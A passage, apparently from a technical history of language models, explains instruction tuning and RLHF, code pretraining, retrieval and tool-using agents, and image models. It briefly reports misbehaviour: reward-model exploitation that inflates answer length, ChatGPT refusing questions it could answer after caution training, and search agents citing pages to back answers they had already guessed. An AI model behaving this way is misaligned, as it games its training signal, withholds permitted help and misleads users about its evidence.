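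Most of these datasets came from academic research and had short answers that a program could check. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A request for a story about a frog has no single correct answer, so researchers needed another way to tell a model which responses were good.

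### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models. The researchers then trained GPT-3 in three stages to produce InstructGPT.

In the first stage, contractors wrote the answers. For the carpet question, a contractor might explain how to blot the stain and rinse it with cold water. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and their answers, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. The model learned to respond to a question with an answer and learned what a good answer looked like.

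The second stage produced a reward model, which scores answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers compared every possible pair within a ranking, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the better answer in each pair a higher score, called its reward. For one prompt with *K* answers, the loss is:

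loss = −(1 / C(*K*, 2)) Σ ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

The sum runs over all the pairs. Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_w is the answer the contractor preferred, *y*_l is the other one, and *r* is the reward. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that the contractor prefers the first answer.

Suppose one answer to the carpet question recommends cold water and another recommends bleach, which damages wool. The contractor prefers the first. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

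The third stage was reinforcement learning. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no further human ratings.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, for example, training will produce longer and longer ones. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the model produced in the first stage. Training maximises:

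E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))] + *γ* E[ln *π*(*x*′)]

E denotes an average. The current model gives answer *y* a probability of *π*, and the first-stage model gave it *π*₀. The penalty's strength is set by *β*. If an answer is 20 times as likely as it was under the first-stage model and *β* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. A reward of 1.4 then counts as 1.1, which is less than an unpenalised reward of 1.2.

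The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, *x*′. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some older tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without making the contractors like the answers less.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on the FLAN dataset (78% of the time) and the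 T0 dataset (79%).

Most of the people who judged the models had also helped produce the training data, which could have favoured InstructGPT. A second group who had produced none of the data had similar preferences, so this probably wasn't the main reason people preferred InstructGPT. But both groups were small and came from the same staffing companies. People can also prefer an answer that is wrong, and InstructGPT still made up facts and accepted questions with false premises.

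InstructGPT could answer questions about programs and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it involved code. It had learned something about following instructions that carried over to tasks with few or no examples in that data. The researchers examined this only informally, but it may have been their most important result for a general-purpose model.

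### GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. It described them as new versions of GPT-3 and Codex, which suggested that its text and code models were still separate. But according to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's later index of its models listed code-davinci-002 as the base of a new series, GPT-3.5, and text-davinci-002 as a fine-tuned version of code-davinci-002. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites the same index and also places the code model first.

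| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | davinci (GPT-3) | Human-written answers and top-rated model answers |
| code-davinci-002 | Not fully documented | Text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Human-written answers and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
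| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

The index doesn't explain how the training of code-davinci-002 differed from GPT-3's, and the model may not have been a direct continuation of the 12-billion-parameter Codex from 2021. The documents do show that OpenAI built its next models for ordinary language on a model it had offered for programming.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and said it had fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) names text-davinci-003 as the starting point, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't confirm this.

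The training method was almost the same as InstructGPT's, but the examples were now conversations. People wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI converted the older InstructGPT examples into the same format. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked some of the chatbot's messages, generated alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them.

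A model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the chat software gives the model the whole conversation so far as a single prompt. If the user follows the carpet question with "What if it's been there for a week?", the model can work out that "it" means the stain, because the first question is still in the prompt. Conversation is therefore a form of in-context learning, and OpenAI's fine-tuning made the model much better at conversation.

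OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, partly because reinforcement learning did not check whether answers were true. Human-written examples could also mislead the model, because the right response depends on what the model has learned rather than what the writer knows. If a writer confidently names an obscure composer, the model may learn to name a composer confidently even when it lacks the information. Training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer. ChatGPT was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers.

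ChatGPT was free and had more than a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire. People used the same text box to write songs, get explanations and correct programs. OpenAI soon made chat the main interface for software developers as well. In 2023 it labelled its older text-completion interface "legacy" and announced it would withdraw text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

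### Whether code improves other abilities

The history of GPT-3.5 encouraged the idea that training on code had improved its general reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual explanations that code is logically consistent, builds large operations out of small ones and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. Researchers can't properly test the idea by comparing OpenAI's models because the company has not described all the differences between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002. They would need models that differ only in how much code they were trained on.

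*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) runs such a test in two ways. The first keeps the total amount of training data fixed, so code replaces some of the text. This may hide a benefit of code, because the model also loses useful text. The second keeps all the text and adds code to it, which may exaggerate the benefit because the model gets more training data overall.

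Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, compared models pretrained with and without code and reported that code helped with reasoning in ordinary language as well as with programming. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reported less favourable results. It compared two models trained on the same number of tokens, one with code in its data and one without. The model trained with code scored 14.38% lower on average on mathematics tests, and slightly lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday knowledge. The code may have taken the place of more useful training data.

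*The Magic Correlations* (2026) also reports that as the share of code in pretraining increased, scores on PIQA and HellaSwag fell, while scores on a test of social reasoning rose. The researchers suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning. They tried only three proportions of code, so these correlations are weak evidence by themselves, but the PIQA and HellaSwag results agree with the fixed-budget experiment.

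*Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024) tested what models learn from code by altering Python training data in several ways. Models kept much of their accuracy on one logic test when the comments were removed. Another change shuffled the names of variables while keeping each program grammatically valid. In a normal program, a line that calculates "total" might come before a line that prints "total". After shuffling, the second line might print something unrelated. Models trained on the shuffled programs lost their logical reasoning ability on every task in the experiment. Learning to follow such links between lines is a plausible benefit of training on code, but it would not necessarily teach a model how a liquid behaves when someone tips a glass.

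### Whether post-training adds abilities or brings them out

Researchers also disagree about how much a model learns after pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it the style and format to use when answering people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If it is right, a small number of good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

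To test it, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers. Three-quarters came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. They used no reinforcement learning. Raters compared the model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

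These figures include ties, so GPT-4's answer was better in 57% of cases. The result is still impressive for so few examples. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In smaller experiments, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but adding more examples alone did not. LIMA could hold a conversation without any conversations in its training data, and adding 30 of them made it much better at this.

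Ye and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's models fit this account fairly well. The reinforcement learning that turned text-davinci-002 into text-davinci-003 made little difference on most language tests. Some abilities got worse after fine-tuning. Given three worked examples, code-davinci-002 identified opinions in laptop reviews with 97% accuracy, compared with 85% for text-davinci-002, although the researchers tested code-davinci-002 on fewer reviews. But these tests had short, fixed answers, so they could not measure the improvements in open-ended writing that mattered to most of OpenAI's customers.

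Human preference is an even weaker test of ability, because a rater may like a fluent answer that contains a mistake. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) therefore measured how often models correctly answered mathematics problems and questions that require several steps. Models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself did far better than models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, so learning an assistant's style was not enough for these tasks. But the gain doesn't prove that the training created a new ability, since the 1,000 relevant examples might instead have made the model more reliable at using an ability it already had.

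One way to separate these possibilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it already finds the right answer once in a hundred tries, training that makes it succeed on the first try has mostly made an existing ability reliable. By this test, Codex had a new ability. Chen and colleagues found that GPT models with up to a few billion parameters solved almost none of the HumanEval problems even in 100 attempts, while Codex models of similar size solved many.

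Codex was fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens, while LIMA's examples contained about 750,000. A model can hardly learn a programming language from 750,000 tokens of household advice and short stories, but it can learn what an answer should look like. The findings are therefore compatible, and the term "post-training" covers both kinds of training.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the source of DeepSeek's gains in competition mathematics, is harder to classify. It strengthens answers the model already produces at least occasionally, which suggests that it brings out existing abilities. But small improvements multiply over a long solution, as in the earlier example of a ten-token answer. Training can therefore produce solutions that were practically out of the base model's reach, even though it could sometimes get each step right. A model that gets each of 20 steps right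 half the time completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate for each step to 95%, it completes the solution 36% of the time.

### Separate coding models and GPT-5.4

OpenAI later returned to separate models for programming. It sold a Codex version of GPT-5.2 alongside the main model, and in February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did not release a general reasoning model numbered 5.3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*.

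GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls it the company's first main reasoning model to incorporate the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in software projects (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Working through typed computer commands (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
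| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 47.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 65.8 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| Matching or beating professionals at office work (GDPval) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |

The clearest sign of a merger is on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.2 trailed the coding model by 15 points and GPT-5.4 by only about 2. On SWE-Bench Pro, the three models' scores were so close that specialisation seems to have made little difference. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5, its next main model, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, higher than all three.

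GPT-5.3-Codex was also much less specialised than its name suggests. It matched GPT-5.2 at office work and beat it at finding facts online. The 2021 Codex was a text model retrained to complete Python functions, but by 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex was a general-purpose model that was especially good at programming. Combining it with the main line was therefore a smaller step than combining the original Codex with a conversational model would have been.

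OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined them. It may have trained GPT-5.4 on the same programming tasks, or started from some of the same parameters. OpenAI kept the name Codex for a product for programmers, and GPT-5.4 ran in both Codex and ChatGPT.

All these scores are OpenAI's own, so they are reasonable evidence of how its models compare with one another but weaker evidence of how well they would do when other people use them. The 2023 survey of code models found that papers reported inconsistent results even on HumanEval, which anyone can run. HumanEval is also too easy to separate the best models now, since code-davinci-002 could already solve 92.1% of its problems in 2022 when given 100 attempts at each. Programming contests, in which outsiders set new problems, are a more independent way to compare general-purpose and specialised systems.

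## From 2021: learning to search the web and use tools

A language model's knowledge stops at the date its developers collected the training data. A model that learned in 2021 that the tennis player Rafael Nadal was 35 may still give that age years later. Its knowledge is also spread across billions of parameters, so nobody can look up which document a claim came from. When the model lacks a fact, it may make up something plausible.

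A search engine helps with all of this because it can supply recent pages and show where they came from. It is separate from the model, so its operator can update its index without retraining the model. The model has to learn when to search, what to type, which results to open and how to cite them, and early systems did only some of these things.

### Retrieving passages before answering

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a text generator with a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They cut the articles into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a BERT network turned each passage into an embedding. A second BERT network did the same for the user's question. The program then retrieved the passages whose embeddings best matched the question, and a transformer with 400 million parameters read the question alongside each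 passage. In simplified form, the probability of an answer was:

*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(passage | question) × *P*(answer | question, passage)

The sum covers the retrieved passages. Suppose there are two, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the generator gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second, the total is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. Training raised this total by adjusting both the generator and the network that encoded questions, which improved the search as well as the writing.

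The system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for a version of T5 that had 11 billion parameters but no retrieval. For factual questions, access to Wikipedia helped more than a much larger network did. GPT-3 also scored lower than this system, which was the best earlier one on that test.

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update the system without retraining it, by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. They asked it who held 82 political posts whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With the 2016 copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 ones.

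However, when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer to a Natural Questions item, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, presumably by using facts stored in its parameters. It could not rephrase an unsuccessful search, because the user's question was its only query.

### WebGPT's text browser

OpenAI gave GPT-3 more control over the search. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser that sent searches to Microsoft's Bing. At each step, the model received a summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page. It had to reply with a command, such as running a search, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of what it had done.

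When the model quoted a passage, the passage was saved with the page's title and web domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved passages, and wrote an answer that cited them.

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so people first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

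Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Much of this success came from choosing the best of 64 answers, which raters preferred to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

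The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because they used the same browser and also cited sources. Reddit users had not written for these criteria, and some questions on the forum received only a few careless answers.

References let raters check an answer without researching the subject themselves. But a rater who sees only the quoted passages may not notice that they come from a poor source or that other pages contradict them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

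### LaMDA and Toolformer

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a conversational model from Google that could use a search system, a calculator and a translator. It drafted a reply, then either sent a query to the tools or replied to the user, depending on the first word of its output. It learned to do this from crowdworkers, who looked up claims in conversations and corrected the replies.

In one conversation, a user asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The model's draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" twice and received two extracts from a gallery's website, neither of which supported the claim. Its final reply left out Miró, mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture,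 and gave the gallery's address.

Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world. It gave a web address in 65% of the replies that needed one, counting any address whether or not the page supported the claim. When the researchers had LaMDA recommend music, about 7% of its replies contained a broken link.

Both WebGPT and LaMDA needed people to demonstrate how to use the tools. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way for a model to produce most of its own examples. They started with GPT-J, the text model that had solved some of the Codex problems, and gave it a few examples of how to call each tool. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, and a program ran them. The researchers kept a call only if it made the following text easier to predict:

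*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

*L*⁺ is the loss on the next few tokens when the model is given the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with a call but no result. The threshold τ sets how large the improvement must be.

For example, in the sentence "Of the 80 seeds, 52 (65%) sprouted," the model might give "65" a probability of 0.05 without a tool, for a loss of 3.0. If a calculator has just returned 0.65 for 52 ÷ 80, the probability might rise to 0.6 and the loss fall to 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the researchers would keep this call because it reduces the loss by more than that. They would discard a calendar call at the same place because it would not help.

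After fine-tuning on the surviving examples, the model could write tool calls in new text. Each time it did, the software paused generation, ran the tool and inserted the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Model | Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | Questions about dates (Dateset) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion parameters | 7.5 | 3.9 | 43.9 |
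| Toolformer, 6.7 billion parameters | 40.4 | 27.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 14.0 | 0.8 | 65.9 |

A calculator and a calendar made up for Toolformer's much smaller size, but Wikipedia search did not. Schick and colleagues attributed this to their simple search engine and to Toolformer's inability to browse the results or try another query. Toolformer also could not use one tool's output as another's input, because its training examples contained only independent calls. Learning to use tools did not make the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so it remained a general language model.

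Chatbots with web search reached the public in 2023, when Microsoft added one to Bing. Modern versions can split a question into several searches, a method that Google calls "query fan-out". To work out whether a pram fits in a particular car, the software might look up the sizes of the folded pram and the boot separately. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) reports an improved version of this method in Google Search, using the model Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

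### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

Demonstrations are expensive, and they tend to teach a model to search the way the demonstrators did. Reinforcement learning can work without them if developers have questions with known answers and a program that can check the model's final answer.

The DeepSeek results mentioned earlier came from this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a pretrained model made 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. The training method then compared each attempt's reward, *r*ᵢ, with the rewards of the other attempts:

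*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. The questions must therefore be hard enough to improve the model, but not so hard that every attempt fails.

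The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried another approach were presumably more likely to end correctly, so training strengthened those habits. The model also began to write "wait" much more often before going back over a step. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. In the revised paper, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition reached 77.9%, compared with 71.0% in the first version.

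After this training, the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was limited in writing and in answering general questions. To produce the version it called R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on other kinds of examples and reward models for requests without a checkable answer.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied the method to search. Their model writes its reasoning, queries and answer as one continuous text, with special markers around each part. For the question "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", the text could develop as follows:

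1. The text starts with instructions for using the search engine, followed by the question.
2. The model writes, between reasoning markers, that it needs the architect's name.
3. It writes "Sydney Opera House architect" between search markers. The closing marker causes the software to pause the model and send the query.
4. The software adds three passages to the text, between markers for retrieved information. One of them names Jørn Utzon.
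5. The model reads the whole text so far and continues with more reasoning and a second query, "Jørn Utzon birthplace".
6. The software adds three more passages, one of which mentions Copenhagen.
7. The model writes "Copenhagen" between answer markers, and the software stops.

The model does nothing here except predict tokens. The software recognises the markers and runs the searches.

In training, the model received a reward only if its answer matched the correct one. Queries that found useful passages made a correct answer more likely, so training reinforced them, just as it had reinforced useful checking in DeepSeek's model. The model searched more as training went on. The researchers excluded the retrieved passages when they adjusted the parameters, because the model had not written them. Without this exclusion, the average score was 34.3% rather than 43.1%.

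The table shows average scores on seven question-answering tests for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One retrieval before answering | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.1% |

The training used data from only two of the seven tests, so the model had learned more than the patterns in those two datasets. It still correctly answered only 19.6% of the questions in MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts. All the searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much tidier than the web. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that also needed no examples of reasoning.

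### Research agents and BrowseComp

Research agents run this cycle of reasoning and searching for much longer and usually finish with a report. OpenAI released one, Deep Research, in February 2025. Developers can build such agents by combining the earlier training methods. MiroMind (2026), a company that makes one, describes training it first on planning and tool use, then on expert examples, then on comparisons ranked by whether the answer was correct, and finally by trial and error in live environments. The system also checks individual steps and the whole chain of evidence before it answers. The company reports that checking individual steps raised accuracy by 26.4 points on a difficult set of BrowseComp questions and cut the number of steps by about 82%.

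BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts that a person would have to piece together from several web pages. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on it in March 2026. According to the software company Vellum, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 91.5%, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%. But the leaderboard site Steel.dev lists a July result of 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and ranks Astra second. It notes that Astra's score came from a single agent, so the two models may have been tested with different set-ups. Gaps of one or two points are weak evidence of which model is better at searching.

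Some of these scores may also come from what the models already know rather than from searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents without any tools and found that they could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions from memory. When the agents had tools, more than half of their queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from search results. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* adds that agents used relevant evidence in their search results less than a third of the time.

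In another experiment, the researchers let the agents search but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, from 44.5% when it answered from memory. Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The agents often knew the answer but abandoned it when they could not confirm it. This lowers a benchmark score, although a user might prefer an agent that drops a claim it cannot support.

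The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every agent scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of the models changed. Memory probably explains much of the difference, but the new facts may also have been harder to find, because the researchers had deliberately left out well-known events.

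A citation is therefore weak evidence of how an agent reached its answer. The agent may have guessed first and then looked for a page to support the guess. The page can still be useful to a reader who opens it and checks whether it supports the claim.

### Running code and operating a computer

Software can use the same method to run programs that a model writes. The model puts a program between markers, and the software runs it and adds the output to the text. None of the GPT-3 models could reverse the letters of a word, but a one-line Python program does it perfectly, so the model only has to write that line correctly. If the program fails, the software adds the error message to the text, and the model can use it to write a corrected version.

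To operate a computer, a model typically receives a picture of the screen and writes an action, such as clicking a given point or typing a file name. Software performs the action and returns a new picture. WebGPT's browser worked similarly, but it gave the model text instead of pictures and accepted only a short list of commands. A model that can use a mouse and keyboard can, in principle, use any program made for people, even if the developers never planned for a model to use it.

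OSWorld 2.0 tests this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. According to Tabbit, a website that summarised the results, OpenAI used the benchmark's offline tasks and partial scoring. If partial scoring gives credit for unfinished tasks, as the name suggests, Astra may have completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. For example, an agent that fills in an expense form correctly but never submits it might earn most of the credit. These scores cannot be compared with GPT-5.4's 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a different version of the test.

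Companies already offer agents that also act outside the computer. In November 2026, Google announced that Gemini could make phone calls and payments for users in the United States. Users see a payment to the wrong company only after it has been made, whereas they can check a doubtful citation before relying on it.

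## From 2021: learning to read and make images

An agent that works from screenshots needs a way to turn each one into input for a language model. A transformer can process any sequence of vectors, but researchers still had to decide how to divide a picture into vectors, how to connect those vectors with words, and how a model built to write text could produce a picture.

### Cutting a picture into patches

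A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a token, a single attention calculation would compare about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by cutting pictures into square patches:

*N* = *HW* / *P*²

*H* and *W* are the picture's height and width in pixels, and *P* is the side of a patch. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the picture becomes 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 tokens, and the number of pairs falls to about 38,000. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The network multiplies these by a matrix to get a vector, then processes the patches as it would words. Fine detail takes much more computation, because doubling the picture's width and height gives 784 patches and 16 times as many comparisons.

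The researchers trained this network, the Vision Transformer, to classify photographs. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. Those networks combine neighbouring pixels by design, whereas the transformer had to learn from the data which patches were neighbours. After pretraining on about 300 million labelled pictures, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. The best earlier system had scored about 88.5% and had taken roughly five times as much processor time to train. The Vision Transformer still needed labels and could only choose from a fixed list of classes.

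### Matching pictures to captions

OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, which was slow because many different captions can suit the same picture. Predicting the words without their order made learning three times as fast. Training the network only to match captions to pictures increased the speed by about another factor of four.

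CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding. Training compares every picture in a batch with every caption and minimises a contrastive loss:

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ln (exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)) + ln (exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ))]

*N* is now the number of pairs in the batch, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scale the model learns. The first logarithm is for choosing the right caption for a picture, and the second for choosing the right picture for a caption.

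Suppose a batch contains two captioned photographs, one of a dog and one of a bridge. If the dog photograph scores 4 with its own caption and 2 with the bridge's, the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. Real batches had 32,768 pairs, so guessing at random would give a loss of about 10.4. To do better, the networks had to place pictures and words with related meanings close together.

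CLIP could then classify ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. The researchers put the name of each of the 1,000 classes into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and computed its embedding. For each photograph, the program chose the class whose sentence had the most similar embedding. The sentence helped because a name alone can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which is both a bird and a construction machine in ImageNet. Using a sentence instead of the name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 sentences for each class added another 3.5 points.

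The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. CLIP still depended on human descriptions, but people had written them for other purposes. A user could make CLIP recognise new kinds of object just by typing their names.

CLIP's results varied widely between subjects. It did better on 16 of 27 datasets than a simple classifier trained for each task on ResNet-50's features. It was more than 20 points ahead on food and more than 10 behind on flower species. It was also weak at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and finding tumours in tissue samples, perhaps because captions on the web seldom give such information. CLIP could only score text that somebody supplied, so it could not answer an open question about a picture.

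### Adding picture input to a language model

Language models could already write answers, so researchers looked for ways to let them take images as input. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) connected DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to an image network trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. They froze the parameters of both and trained only new parts between them.

One of the new parts reduced each picture to 64 vectors. The others were attention layers placed between Chinchilla's existing ones, with queries from the text and keys and values from the picture. The model multiplied each new layer's output by tanh(*α*), with *α* starting at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, Flamingo at first wrote exactly what Chinchilla would have written. Training then changed *α* so that information from the picture could affect the text. Chinchilla's own weights stayed frozen, which protected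 it from catastrophic forgetting.

The training objective was next-token prediction with pictures added to the context:

*L* = −Σᵢ ln *P*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁, pictures so far)

Flamingo's training data included text and pictures from 43 million web pages, in their original order, and about 2.1 billion captioned pictures. Training on the web pages enabled Flamingo to use worked examples that alternated pictures and text in a prompt, as GPT-3 did with text alone. With 32 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest version beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 tasks. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, it scored 67.6, compared with 80.2 for a system fine-tuned on 444,000 examples.

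Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, found a much simpler connection for their model, LLaVA. They passed each picture through CLIP's image network and multiplied the results by a single matrix, **W**:

**H** = **WZ**

**Z** holds CLIP's vectors for the parts of the picture, and **H** holds vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processed the vectors in **H** as if they were words. The first stage of training changed only **W**, using 595,000 captioned pictures. The second also fine-tuned Vicuna, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. The loss was again next-token prediction, but counted only the tokens of the answers.

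The researchers had GPT-4, rather than people, write those answers and their questions from captions and the coordinates of objects in each picture. For a photograph of people packing a car, it wrote a question about the difficulties they faced and an answer about fitting in all the luggage. This made varied examples easy to produce, but GPT-4 never received the pictures, so it could add plausible details that were not in them.

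LLaVA's descriptions could be inconsistent. In two separate conversations about one photograph, it first described a man ironing on the back of a van, then a man holding a ladder on top of an SUV. Like Flamingo, it accepted pictures as input but produced only text.

### Writing a picture as tokens

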